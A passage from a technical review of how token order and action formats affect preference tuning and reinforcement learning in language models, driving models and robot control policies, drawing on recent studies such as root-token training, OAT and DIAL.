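$$a + \log\sigma(b) - \log\sigma(c)$$

and its derivatives at the start are 1, ½ and −½. After the step, SLOW has a probability of 0.73, while LEFT has 0.62 after SLOW and 0.38 after FAST. Multiplying these out gives the probabilities of the four decisions, and so the middle column of numbers below. The last column gives the same step for a policy with one joint token per decision, where the step adds 1 to the score of LEFT-SLOW and subtracts 1 from that of LEFT-FAST.

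| Probability after one step (0.50 at the start) | Manoeuvre first | Speed first | Joint token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, if the car moves left | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Slow, if the car keeps its lane | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Moves left | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Some of the difference comes from step length, because the same unit step moves the margin further in the last two columns. But shortening those steps until all three policies reach 0.73 in the first row doesn't remove the difference. The speed-first car still drives slowly in its own lane 58% of the time, up from 50%, and both the speed-first and joint-token cars move left 53% of the time.

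The person expressed no view on how fast to drive in the lane. The speed-first policy has generalised usefully from one comparison if they like slow driving near cyclists, but if they meant only that overtaking should be slow, the policy has learned something they didn't ask for.

The advantage reverses if the person instead prefers "left, slow" to "keep, slow". The speed-first policy then changes only the chance of moving left at slow speed. In the manoeuvre-first policy, SLOW comes after the point where the two outputs first differ, so the step raises its probability after LEFT to 0.62 and lowers it after KEEP to 0.38. This car is now more likely to drive fast when it stays in its lane, although both outputs in the pair were slow. Neither order limits every comparison's effect to the choice being compared, so the better order depends on which choices people will want to correct separately.

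### What shared weights change

A neural network doesn't store a separate number for each choice. After a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of the margin $M$, the log probability of any token $v$ in any context $h$ changes by roughly

$$\eta\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid h) \cdot \nabla_\theta M$$

In the manoeuvre-first table, this product is zero for SLOW after KEEP because the margin doesn't depend on that entry. A network uses the same weights to compute SLOW after LEFT and SLOW after KEEP, so the product is rarely zero.

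Adding a fourth number to the manoeuvre-first table is enough to show the effect. This number adds to the log odds of SLOW after both manoeuvres, so the same unit step now raises the probability of SLOW to 0.88 after LEFT and to 0.73 after KEEP. The shared opening tokens' own terms cancel in the loss, but updates for later tokens can still change these tokens' probabilities in the same way. In a network, the order therefore influences how far a change spreads but does not set strict limits on it.

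### Training only the first token

The closest test of how far such changes spread in a large model comes from reinforcement learning. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced Root-token Policy Optimization, which trains a single token near the start of the answer. The models begin by opening a block for written reasoning. The next token is either a single line break, which starts a long piece of reasoning, or a double line break, which closes the block so that the model goes straight to a shorter answer.

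The researchers first fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers in both modes. They then ran fewer than 60 updates on about 1,000 problems, mostly to teach the model when each mode pays off:

1. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, eight in each mode.
2. Every answer in a mode earns the number of correct answers among those eight, with a bonus of about 6% for the short mode.
3. The method compares this reward with the average for the same mode across the batch of problems.
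4. The update changes the probability of the mode token only. The rest of the answer serves to measure success, and the KL penalty also covers just the one token.

On three sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 78.6% when it always reasoned at length and 43.4% when it never did. After the first stage, it chose long reasoning on 57% of problems and scored 63.8%. Root-token training lowered those figures to 45% and 62.0%.

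The effect of training on the token is clearer in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. On MATH500, the easiest of the three sets, the model's use of the long mode fell from 70% to 32%, and its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 79.5%. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, its use of the long mode rose from 73% to 94%, and its accuracy rose from 34.4% to 43.8%.

Root-token training could update all the weights, but its effect stayed mostly at the root token. When the researchers forced Qwen3-8B into one mode or the other, its accuracy in mathematics was only 0.8 points lower than before the training. A 1.2-billion-parameter model lost 2 points in each mode. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a similar but unwanted separation. Further training on instructions stopped a group of nine-billion-parameter models from opening the reasoning block, and their accuracy fell to between 22% and 34%.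 When the researchers opened the block for them, the models kept their earlier competence, except those drilled on repeated solutions.

Root-token training takes little computation, but training every token can work better. Kim and colleagues estimate that root-token training needs about 2% of the computation of AdaptThink, which updates the whole answer. With equal computation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about the same on MATH500 with either method (80.4% and 80.8%), but it reasoned at length on 43% of problems after root-token training and 90% after AdaptThink. With its usual amount of computation, AdaptThink reached 82.0%, and the model reasoned at length on only 23% of problems.

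The reward here was correctness, so applying the result to preferences is an inference. The corresponding DPO pair would contain only the two mode tokens, and its margin would be the log odds of one mode against the other. If the pair included full answers, DPO would also train the model on every token after the mode token.

### Decisions in the middle of an answer

The choice that matters most may come well after the first token. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a way to find such choices and build DPO pairs around them. The developers sample many completions of a partial answer and count how many are correct. They repeat this at different points until they find single tokens that sharply raise or lower the chance of success. Each pair then has one good token and one bad token, and everything before them becomes part of the prompt. Shared text at the start of two answers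 cancels in the DPO loss, so moving it into the prompt doesn't change the loss.

In one of the report's examples, GPT-4o starts a mathematics problem with a 31% chance of success. One word makes success likely, but a later token, which the model gave only a 12% probability, makes it uncertain again. The final answer is correct, so ordinary DPO would reward both tokens, and it would reinforce the harmful one especially strongly because it was improbable.

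Phi-4 scored 77.1% on the MATH benchmark after supervised fine-tuning. One-token pairs raised this to 80.5%, whereas full-length pairs alone raised it to 77.6%. Full-length pairs did better on a test of general chat answers, scoring 69.8 against 66.5, and using both kinds in turn gave 75.4. The two sets also differed in their tasks and in how answers were judged, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training one token.

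Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, start from the idea that correct solutions to a problem pass through the same few essential facts or steps, which they call decision pivots. For each question, they collect several solutions that reach the correct answer. A version of the model fine-tuned on the subject lists the pivots that most of these solutions share and writes a short solution around them. They then use DPO to train the original model to prefer the short solution to each of the longer ones.

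With five pieces of reasoning per question, this raised the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 42.0% to 50.4% on logic questions, from 15.9% to 28.6% on medical questions and from 63.6% to 69.2% on MATH500. Supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of short solutions gave 46.5%, 24.9% and 67.1%. The medical questions are multiple choice, and 15.9% is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so part of that gain may come from the model learning to give a usable answer.

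To check that pivots exist, the researchers marked them by hand in 500 questions. For 87% of the questions, at least one of the small model's ten attempts mentioned the pivots. This shows that the model can find them, but not that wrong answers leave them out.

Cho and colleagues argue that DPO raises token probabilities "precisely" at the pivots, where the solutions differ. Prefix cancellation doesn't support this, because it ends at the first token that differs. A rewritten solution probably departs from the original within the first few words, and every later token stays in the loss, even where it repeats the same facts. The preferred solutions were also shorter, and the model's reasoning averaged 1,184 tokens after training on its own unedited reasoning but 750 after DPO. The gains may come from the pivots, the brevity or the better-informed rewriting. Pairs that share a beginning and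 differ only at a pivot would test the explanation more directly.

### When should the decision come first?

A comparison can easily target the decision if it comes first. Two answers with different decisions then differ at the first token, and cutting both off after that token trains only the decision. If the reasoning comes first, two answers will usually diverge in its opening sentence. The comparison adds up a term for each token, so the final decision contributes only one term among hundreds. Developers can instead give both answers the same reasoning and different decisions. The reasoning terms then cancel, but the comparison directly trains the decision only when it follows that particular reasoning.

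The drawback is that a left-to-right model must then choose before it has written out any reasoning. A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so if LEFT is the first token, the car has to account for the oncoming traffic, the width of the road and the cyclist's speed within that amount. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can build on intermediate results. The 35-point gap between Qwen3-8B's two modes suggests how much this can help on hard mathematics, even though the short mode still allowed some working in the answer.

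Answering first can also help. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model had to pick the one true statement from several about an image. Asking for the answer before the justification cut its error measure from 0.092 to 0.050. The proposed explanation is that writing about a false statement can make the model more likely to choose it. In a related test with another model, 3.2% of the reason-first outputs ended before giving an answer, but excluding them barely changed the result. The task requires recognising something in a picture, with few intermediate steps, so reasoning first probably had little benefit.

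Diffusion language models can settle tokens in a different order from the one in which they appear in the text. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that these models tend to settle the simpler reasoning tokens before the answer, even when the prompt asks for the answer first. But *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that such a model can commit to its answer before finishing the reasoning that precedes it in the text. In a format with a marked place for the answer, making the model fill that place later improved accuracy in all three models tested.

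The mode token partly avoids this problem in left-to-right models. It comes first and is easy to train, but it only sets how much the model reasons, which the model can often predict from the question alone. That prediction is still imperfect. Kim and colleagues found that a model's confidence in the short mode was only weakly related to whether its answers were correct.

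## How does the choice of action format affect what a control policy learns?

Robotics offers some of the most direct tests of output formats, because researchers can encode the same recorded motions in several ways, train similar policies on each version and count how often the robot succeeds. Most of the experiments below trained policies to imitate demonstrations, and one used reinforcement learning from scratch on task rewards. None used preference fine-tuning, so they show how a format affects a policy's first training, and what they imply for later tuning is an inference.

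### Bins, frequencies and learned tokens

Suppose a robot arm plans its next 32 commands as one chunk. Each command has seven numbers (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper), so the chunk has 224. *OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of turning such a chunk into tokens.

Per-dimension binning, usually with 256 bins, uses one token for each of these numbers. If the range is −1 to 1, a decoder that returns the middle of each bin is off by at most 0.004, so precision is rarely a problem. The larger problem is that long sequences are slow to generate. A small policy took 517 milliseconds to emit 224 tokens one by one, compared with about 27 milliseconds for a format with eight tokens. A long sequence also gives the policy more chances to make a mistake. If it picked each token correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get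 all 224 right only about 10% of the time, compared with 92% for eight tokens. Many of these errors would be harmless, because an adjacent bin gives nearly the same command, but each one becomes part of the context for later tokens.

FAST, which Pertsch and colleagues introduced in 2025, shortens the sequence by describing frequencies. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the $H$ successive values of one control, $a_0$ to $a_{H-1}$, as $H$ coefficients:

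$$c_k = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} a_t \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k\,(t+\tfrac12)}{H}\right)$$

The first coefficient is proportional to the average value, the next few describe slow changes, and the last ones describe rapid jitter. In a smooth motion, most of the later coefficients are close to zero, and rounding makes them exactly zero. Byte pair encoding, a compression method that many language models use for text, then replaces common runs of coefficients with single tokens. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the method cut the average chunk from 224 tokens to 44.

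FAST can fail when the policy emits a sequence of tokens that doesn't describe any motion. Different tokens can expand to different numbers of coefficients, but the decoder needs exactly 224. If a sequence expands to 220, the decoder has to reject or repair it.

Learned tokenizers avoid this. An encoder network compresses the chunk into a few tokens, and a decoder network turns any sequence of tokens back into some motion. QueST, for example, needs only eight tokens for 32 commands. But it is trained only to reconstruct the commands from all eight tokens, so its training doesn't favor putting the most important information in the first one. A policy that emits the tokens from left to right may have to choose a detail of the motion before its general direction.

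### Ordered Action Tokenization

Liu and colleagues designed Ordered Action Tokenization, or OAT, to put the general direction first. The tokenizer trains as follows:

1. An encoder reads the 32 commands together with eight extra vectors, called registers. Each register gathers information from all the commands and from earlier registers, but not from later ones.
2. Each register produces four numbers, which the tokenizer rounds to 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels. This gives 8 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 1,000, possible tokens.
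3. The training program picks a random number $K$ from 1 to 8, keeps the first $K$ tokens and replaces the rest with a mask. This step is called nested dropout.
4. A decoder tries to reconstruct all 32 commands from the tokens that are left. Training adjusts the encoder, registers and decoder to reduce the squared error.

A separate policy then learns to predict the eight tokens from left to right, given the robot's recent observations. The policy can stop predicting after any number of tokens and still produce a complete, though rough, motion.

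In a follow-up, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, derived why nested dropout creates an order. Let $\varepsilon(K)$ be the average error with $K$ tokens, and let $\Delta_i = \varepsilon(i-1) - \varepsilon(i)$ be the improvement from adding token $i$. The training loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_K[\varepsilon(K)] = \varepsilon(0) - \sum_i P(K \ge i)\,\Delta_i$$

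In the follow-up, $K$ is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 or 8 when there are eight tokens. Training therefore always keeps the first token, and keeps the second 75% of the time, the next two 50% and the last four 25%. An improvement from the first token counts four times as much as one from the last, so training moves the most useful information into the earlier tokens. In an example from the conference version of *OAT* by Liu, Han and colleagues, the squared error was 0.592 with one token, 0.446 with two, 0.038 with four and 0.009 with all eight.

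The original experiments trained small policies with the same main network on four simulated benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Format | LIBERO | RoboMimic | MetaWorld | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | 14.4 | 39.5 | 14.5 | 27.7 |
| FAST | 23.0 | 24.0 | 7.1 | 13.2 |
| QueST | 48.2 | 66.9 | 17.9 | 52.3 |
| Continuous diffusion | 36.6 | 67.1 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
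| OAT, eight tokens | 56.3 | 73.1 | 24.4 | 54.6 |
| OAT without nested dropout | 35.2 | 61.1 | 17.6 | 48.5 |

Binning and FAST reproduce recorded motions very accurately, yet they have the lowest scores, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good policy. Removing nested dropout lowered OAT's scores by 6 to 21 points and left it below QueST on every benchmark.

This shows that nested dropout helps, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of token order. Nested dropout also changes what the tokens contain, and a decoder trained with missing tokens may handle wrong ones better. A cleaner test would keep the finished tokenizer fixed and train two policies, one to predict its tokens forwards and the other backwards.

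FAST's scores also depend on how the system handles invalid sequences. Liu and colleagues explain in the follow-up that the system rejected them in these experiments. Producing invalid sequences is a real fault, but FAST might have scored higher with a decoder that repaired them or a policy that could emit only valid ones.

On a physical arm, OAT succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts at each of two tasks, compared with 14 and 11 for diffusion and 11 and 8 for QueST. When the policy used fewer than four tokens, the arm often got close but failed at the last precise movement, such as putting a ball fully into a cup. This fits the idea that later tokens encode the finer details.

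The follow-up tested much larger policies built on pretrained vision-language models of two and three billion parameters. Binning still did poorly. The follow-up also tested generating 16 OAT tokens in five groups, with each token chosen independently of the others in its group. With the larger model, success rates were nearly the same as with one-by-one generation (63.8% and 63.7%), but with the smaller one, success fell from 56.8% to 50.6%.

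### The same bins with a different action head

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Discrete Diffusion VLA* that discrete commands are not too crude, despite binning's low scores. They compared five action heads on Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with no earlier robot training. They trained each version on all four LIBERO task suites together for 30,000 steps, with the same learning rate. The heads that used bins had 256 per number.

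| Action head | Average success (%) | Success on the long tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bins, one after another | 81.2 | 69.3 |
| FAST | 91.1 | 87.0 |
| Bins, all at once | 94.2 | 89.0 |
| Continuous diffusion | 94.9 | 90.8 |
| Discrete diffusion over bins | 95.1 | 90.4 |

Emitting all the bins at once raised the average by 13 points, so rounding to bins can't explain the low score in the first row. The differences among the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance, assuming 500 test runs per suite, as in the main experiments.

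Liang and colleagues point out that a left-to-right policy can't revise an early mistake or take later commands into account. They also blame a "unimodal" objective, one that can favour only a single kind of action. That explanation is less convincing, because a softmax over bins can give high probability to two widely separated values. Slow learning is another possible cause, since all the heads trained for the same number of steps at the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

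The head that emits all the bins at once predicts each number independently, so it could in principle combine halves of two incompatible motions, as with the car that swerves and brakes. Discrete diffusion reduces that risk by filling in high-confidence tokens first and re-predicting low-confidence ones over 12 rounds. It scored only 0.9 points higher, but people demonstrating the LIBERO tasks probably seldom chose incompatible motions in the same situation, so the benchmark may not reveal this weakness.

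The same may be true of regression heads, which return one trajectory for each input. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half pass one metre to the right, squared error is lowest for a path straight into the obstacle. Absolute error is the same for every path between those two, so it doesn't rule out a collision. But a regression head trained with absolute error scored 97.1% on LIBERO, the highest result in Liang and colleagues' main experiments.

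Continuous diffusion can represent both ways around an obstacle, but it needs repeated computation. With 50 steps, it took 200 milliseconds per chunk of actions, compared with 31 milliseconds for bins emitted all at once. It may also preserve less of what the vision-language model had already learned. Changing the look of objects in one test suite reduced the success rate by 29.0 points for continuous diffusion and 20.4 points for discrete diffusion. Rewording the instructions reduced it by 2.4 and 0.8 points, respectively.

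Liang and colleagues attribute this to the diffusion head's separate loss, which pulls the network away from its original training on tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because the head that outputs all its bins at once also trains on tokens, and it still lost 8.0 points when the instructions changed.

A format's score depends heavily on the network and decoder around it, so a single ranking means little. On LIBERO's long tasks, FAST succeeded 87% of the time here but only 23% of the time in the small OAT experiments. It beat one-by-one binning on those tasks in both studies, but lost to it on the other three benchmarks in the OAT paper.

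### Neighbouring bins

A softmax treats bins as unrelated labels, although a steering angle of 5° is much closer to 0° than to 25°. Tang and Agrawal addressed this in 2020. According to Bian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RN-D*, they first showed that giving each control its own softmax over bins often improved reinforcement learning, and then built the order of the bins into the policy. In their ordinal parameterisation, the network outputs a raw number $u_j$ for each bin, and the score of bin $i$ is

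$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \log \sigma(u_j) + \sum_{j > i} \log\big(1 - \sigma(u_j)\big)$$

Since $\log\sigma(u) - \log(1-\sigma(u)) = u$, each bin's score equals the previous bin's score plus its own $u_i$. The policy can therefore represent the same distributions as an ordinary softmax, but a training step has different effects.

For example, a policy might choose among 11 steering angles, from 25° left to 25° right in steps of 5°, each with a probability of 9.1%. The table shows the effect of one unit step along the gradient that makes "straight ahead" more likely.

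| Steering angle | Ordinary bins | Ordinal bins |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 21.4% | 20.4% |
| 5° left or right, each | 7.9% | 13.0% |
| 25° left or right, each | 7.9% | 5.2% |

When a policy is trained on an example of steering straight, ordinary bins make every other angle less likely by the same amount, whereas ordinal bins make small angles more likely too. This reduces the number of training examples needed if steering nearly straight is nearly as good, but it is harmful if there is a bollard 5° to the right.

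Bian and colleagues returned to ordinary bins, with 41 per control, and compared them with the usual Gaussian policy, which outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve. They tested each policy with a standard network and with one that had extra normalisation and shortcut connections. All four versions learned through PPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy, and used the same design for the network that estimates future reward. Across 20 simulated walking and manipulation tasks, bins with the modified network did best overall. The best alternative needed 1.3 to 1.9 times as many steps of experience to reach the same performance.

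One reason may be noise in the gradient. Consider a single control and a reward $R$ that is the same whatever the policy does, so that the true gradient is zero. The average squared size of a sampled gradient is

$$\text{Gaussian: } \frac{R^2}{\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad \text{bins: } R^2\Big(1 - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the bell curve and $p_j$ is the probability of bin $j$. A Gaussian policy usually narrows as it learns. At $\sigma = 0.1$ its noise is $100R^2$, while the noise for bins never reaches $R^2$. The first formula is for the gradient with respect to the mean and the second is for the gradient with respect to the bins' scores, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. But Bian and colleagues also measured the gradients during training and found that those of the Gaussian policies were often orders of magnitude noisier.

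They then kept the bins in the network but, instead of sampling one, averaged their values, weighted by probability, and used the result as the mean of a Gaussian. Most of the improvement disappeared, so the benefit seems to depend on sampling a bin and training on its probability, not just on having bins in the network. Performance was often stable between about 11 and 101 bins but got worse towards 1,001. The researchers left out ordinal scores to keep the comparison simple, so their experiments don't show whether using the bins' order would have helped further.

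### Absolute and relative commands

The same motion can also have different numbers. If a hand is at 10 cm and should move 1 cm per step, a policy can output:

- absolute positions: 11, 12, 13
- changes from the previous step: 1, 1, 1
- changes from the start of the chunk: 1, 2, 3

*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these formats using over 500 trained models and more than 13,000 attempts on physical robots.

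Predicting each position as a change from the previous step works poorly because the errors add up. If every predicted change is 1 mm too large, the sixtieth position is off by 60 mm, whereas the same error in changes measured from the start of the chunk leaves each position off by 1 mm. Feng and colleagues showed that, for a chunk of $k$ commands, adding up the steps can multiply the overall error by about $(2k+1)/\pi$ in the worst case, or 39 when $k$ is 60. In their first tests, measuring from the start of the chunk did better by about 10 points on average, so they used that format for relative commands from then on.

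They also compared commands for the hand's position with commands for the joint angles. The table shows the average scores across their physical and simulated tasks.

| Policy | Hand, absolute | Hand, relative | Joints, absolute | Joints, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 63.4 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| Flow matching | 71.9 | 82.9 | 79.6 | 88.0 |

Relative commands scored 8 to 15 points higher than absolute commands in each comparison of averages, but not in every task. For example, a regression policy for joint angles that learned several tasks together scored 94.4 at touching a cube with absolute commands and 88.8 with relative ones.

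The experiment varied more than the action format. All the policies learned to predict 60 commands, but the robots carried out all 60 absolute commands before planning again and only 30 relative ones. Earlier tests had found these settings best for each format. Comparing the formats at their best settings is a sensible way to choose one for a real robot, but it meant the relative policies observed the scene twice as often.

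Whether it was better to command the hand or the joints depended more on the circumstances. If the policy commands the hand's position, a solver has to convert that position into joint angles, and the conversion can go wrong in some poses. Commanding the joints directly avoids the solver, but the policy then has to learn how the arm's geometry relates to the camera image. Joint commands usually worked better for a single robot with plenty of data, especially with flow matching.

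Commands for the hand became more competitive, and sometimes did better, when the researchers trained on two kinds of robot or started from the pretrained policy π0. The π0 test is the closest of these experiments to later tuning, and relative commands kept their advantage in it. But it used demonstrations, so it doesn't show that training on comparisons between pairs of motions would have the same effect.

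### When small rounding errors become large

A policy that rounds its actions will drift slightly from the expert it imitates. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, worked out how much reward this can cost. In their analysis a task lasts $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, the policy learns from $n$ demonstrations, and rounding moves an action by $\varepsilon_q$ on average. Suppose the system is stable, so that the effects of a small disturbance die away, and the policy is smooth, so that its action probabilities change gradually from one state to the next. If the expert's actions are partly random, the policy falls short of the expert's total reward by at most the order of

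$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; H^2\,\varepsilon_q$$

The set $\Pi$ contains the policies that training can choose from, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. More demonstrations shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. Cao and Xie also proved that, in the worst case, no method that builds each step's policy from data up to that step can do better than the order of $H(1/\sqrt{n} + \varepsilon_q)$, so some performance loss from rounding is unavoidable in general.

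Their analysis favours bins over learned tokenizers. Binning moves every action by at most $\varepsilon_q$. If $q(u)$ is the rounded version of action $u$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|q(u) - q(u')\| \le \|u - u'\| + 2\varepsilon_q$$

so similar actions stay similar. A learned tokenizer may have a small error only on average, over the situations in the demonstrations. Once rounding has nudged the robot into a slightly different situation, the expert would choose a slightly different action, and the tokenizer might turn that into something far away. Cao and Xie constructed a stable system with a smooth, non-random expert in which the average rounding error can be arbitrarily small but the policy still loses a fixed amount of reward per step, even with unlimited demonstrations.

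This seems to conflict with the OAT experiments, in which learned tokens easily beat bins. But the theory treats each action as one choice and assumes that the policy class contains the rounded expert, so it leaves out the difficulty of emitting 224 tokens in a row. The constructed system also shows only that a learned tokenizer can fail badly, not how often it will. The experiments measured average success on tasks similar to the demonstrations, where a learned tokenizer should perform best.

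### Does better vision help?

Learned tokens may have another drawback. Eight OAT tokens with 1,000 possible values each can carry at most $8\log_2 1000 \approx 80$ bits. In *The Compression Gap*, Shiba (2026) argues that this limit stops a policy from benefiting fully from a better vision encoder, the network that processes camera images.

On ten LIBERO tasks, Shiba replaced a small encoder, ResNet-18, with SigLIP, a richer one trained on images and text from the web. The success rate with continuous diffusion rose by 21.2 points in a smaller policy and 26.0 in a larger one, but with OAT it rose by only 3.6 and 10.4. Two other encoders raised the diffusion score further, from 57.6% with SigLIP to 62.8% and 63.8%, while OAT's fell from 57.4% to 44.2% and 51.0%.

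These results suggest that the benefit of better vision depends on the action format, but the case for an 80-bit limit is weak. Eighty bits can distinguish about $10^{24}$ motions, and the policy may not have reached that limit. If it had, a larger vocabulary should have helped the better encoder, SigLIP, most. Shiba tried vocabularies of 1,000, 1,920 and 4,375 tokens, and SigLIP's score barely changed, at 57.4%, 57.8% and 58.6%. The gap between the encoders went from 3.6 points to 15.2 and back to 4.0, mainly because ResNet-18's score dropped to 42.6% at the middle size and then recovered.

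Liu and colleagues had tested the same vocabularies on LIBERO and found the opposite pattern, with 54.6% at 1,920 tokens and 46.9% at 4,375. With ResNet-18, the default encoder in their code, Shiba got 42.6% and 54.6%. The dip may therefore be due to chance variation in training. Liu and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, whereas Shiba reported the best score during training and left tests with several seeds to future work.

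### Possible effects on preference fine-tuning

Some effects on preference fine-tuning can be worked out from the formats themselves, although none of these studies tested them. With ordinal bins, training on a preference between two neighbouring angles also changes the probabilities of many others. Suppose a person prefers steering straight ahead to steering 5° right. The DPO margin is then $-u_j$ for the 5° bin, so an update lowers only $u_j$. The scores for all angles further right include $u_j$, so every right turn becomes less likely. Starting from equal probabilities, a unit step lowers each right turn from 9.1% to 4.7% and raises straight ahead and every left turn to 12.8%. The car becomes less likely to turn right at all, whether or not the person meant that. With ordinary bins, the same step raises straight ahead to 22.5%, lowers 5° right to 3.0% and leaves the other nine angles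 at 8.3% each.

OAT would change which tokens two motions share. When two token sequences begin the same way, the shared opening tokens cancel out of the DPO loss. If two grasps differ only in their final precision, the tokens for the broad motion could therefore drop out of the loss. With bins in time order, the shared tokens would instead cover the first few moments of the movement. But OAT doesn't guarantee that similar motions begin with the same tokens, so someone would have to check this on real pairs.

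A learned tokenizer may also limit what tuning can reach, because some useful motions may have no token sequence that decodes to them. If the demonstrations never included a slow, gentle approach, for example, there may be no sequence that produces one, and preference fine-tuning of the policy alone can't add it. Bins can express any combination of commands within their range, to the nearest bin, even if the policy almost never chooses it. The format that works best for imitation could therefore be a poor choice for later correction, particularly if people want behaviour unlike the demonstrations.

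## Which faults of a trained control policy can later tuning correct?

Suppose a robot arm picks up the cheese when asked for the butter. Its policy may be able to grasp the butter but almost always choose the cheese, it may reach for the butter but close the gripper a centimetre too early, or it may have no usable grasp for butter. Whether later tuning can correct the fault depends partly on what the tuning changes.

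| Tuning changes | It needs | It leaves fixed |
|---|---|---|
| All the policy's weights | A way to make a chosen motion more probable | The output format |
| A correction added to each command (a residual) | The final commands | The base policy's own output |
| The random numbers from which a generative policy starts (noise steering) | A diffusion or flow-matching head | The mapping from random numbers to motions |
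| A compact internal code for the scene | Access to internal features | The network that turns the code into motions |
| The strengths of learned steering directions | Access to the action head and a target position | The weights and the directions |

The driving studies below train on preferences or ratings. The robot studies train on rewards for task success or on a supplied target, so we can only infer how their results apply to preference fine-tuning.

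### Changing all the weights

Tuning all the weights could in principle teach a policy anything that its network and output format can express. This is harder with a diffusion head, because policy-gradient methods raise the log probability of actions that earned a high reward, and that probability is impractical to compute for a diffusion policy. The policy can produce the same action through many sequences of denoising steps, whose probabilities would all have to be added up.

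DPPO, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each denoising step as an action in its own right, as Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *OGPO*, explain. The log probability of one route is then a simple sum:

$$\log p_\theta(a_K, \dots, a_0 \mid s) = \log p(a_K) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(a_{k-1} \mid a_k, s)$$

Here $s$ is the robot's observation, $a_K$ is pure noise and $a_0$ is the finished action chunk. Each denoising step samples from a Gaussian, so every term is easy to compute. Flow-matching steps are deterministic, so a related method, ReinFlow, adds a little noise to each one.

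The drawback is that the robot has to make many attempts. If an episode has 50 chunks with 10 denoising steps each, 500 decisions share the credit for one success. OGPO ends this sequence after each chunk and scores the chunk with a critic, a network that estimates an action's future reward. The policy can then train on many candidate chunks without moving the robot.

Patil and colleagues report that OGPO brings even poorly initialised imitation policies close to full success, with no expert data in the store of online experience. They argue that narrower methods, such as noise steering and residuals, learn quickly when the base policy already covers good actions but explore new behaviour poorly.

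### When every sample is the same manoeuvre

Tuning every weight doesn't help much if the policy's samples are all alike. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* that driving policies usually have this problem. The training data contains one logged path per scene, and the samples cluster around it as small variations of one manoeuvre.

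Lu and colleagues tested this on WOD-E2E, a Waymo dataset in which people rated several possible paths for each scene. The rater feedback score, which runs from 0 to 10, depends on how closely a trajectory matches the well-rated paths. The logged human drives average 8.13. For each scene, they sampled up to 128 trajectories from each of four existing driving models and kept each model's best one. All four models still scored below the human drivers.

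Their method, DIAL, adds eight intents: cruise, accelerate, decelerate, U-turn, and left and right versions of turning and changing lane. It works as follows:

1. Geometric rules label each logged path with an intent. The model learns to imitate the path given the label, which training sometimes blanks out.
2. To sample a trajectory, the model combines its predictions with and without the intent, a technique called classifier-free guidance.
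3. During preference training, the model produces two trajectories for each intent, or 16 per scene, and a variant of the rater score grades them.
4. Each update favours trajectories that beat their group's average, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.
5. When the car drives, a small classifier chooses the intent.

After only the first two steps, the best of 128 trajectories spread over all the intents scored 9.14. These steps added no new paths to the data, so the model evidently learned from lane changes in some scenes to propose them in others.

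Variety matters in the fourth step because of how the method turns scores into updates. If $R_i$ is the score of trajectory $i$, its weight in the update is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Two trajectories that score 7.00 and 7.02 get weights of about −1 and +1, and so do two that score 4 and 8. A group of near-copies therefore pushes the policy just as hard over a trivial difference as a varied group does over a choice of manoeuvre.

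To test the mixture of intents, Lu and colleagues kept 16 trajectories per scene but drew them all from a single intent. The table gives the best score each run reached on 100 held-out driving sequences.

| Intents in each group of 16 | Best score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.70 |
| That of the top-rated path | 7.73 |
| That of the logged path | 7.78 |
| The classifier's prediction | 7.86 |
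| One at random | 7.99 |
| All eight, two trajectories each | 8.21 |

Every single-intent run got worse again before training ended. But other settings mattered about as much as the mixture of intents. With all eight intents but the standard rater score as the reward, the best result was 7.99, and with one trajectory per intent it was 7.96. The same 100 sequences were also used to pick the best checkpoint, which makes every row except the first look better than it should. The evidence that ordinary samples lack variety is therefore stronger than the evidence that each group needs all eight intents.

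### Preference tuning with tokens and fixed trajectories

In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) tuned a MotionLM-type model, whose motion tokens supply the log probabilities that DPO needs. The model produced 12 trajectories for each scene, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, picked the best one using camera images and map views of the candidates. The researchers then paired that trajectory with each of the other 11.

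| Training | Rater score | Average distance from the preferred path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 7.29 | 3.11 |
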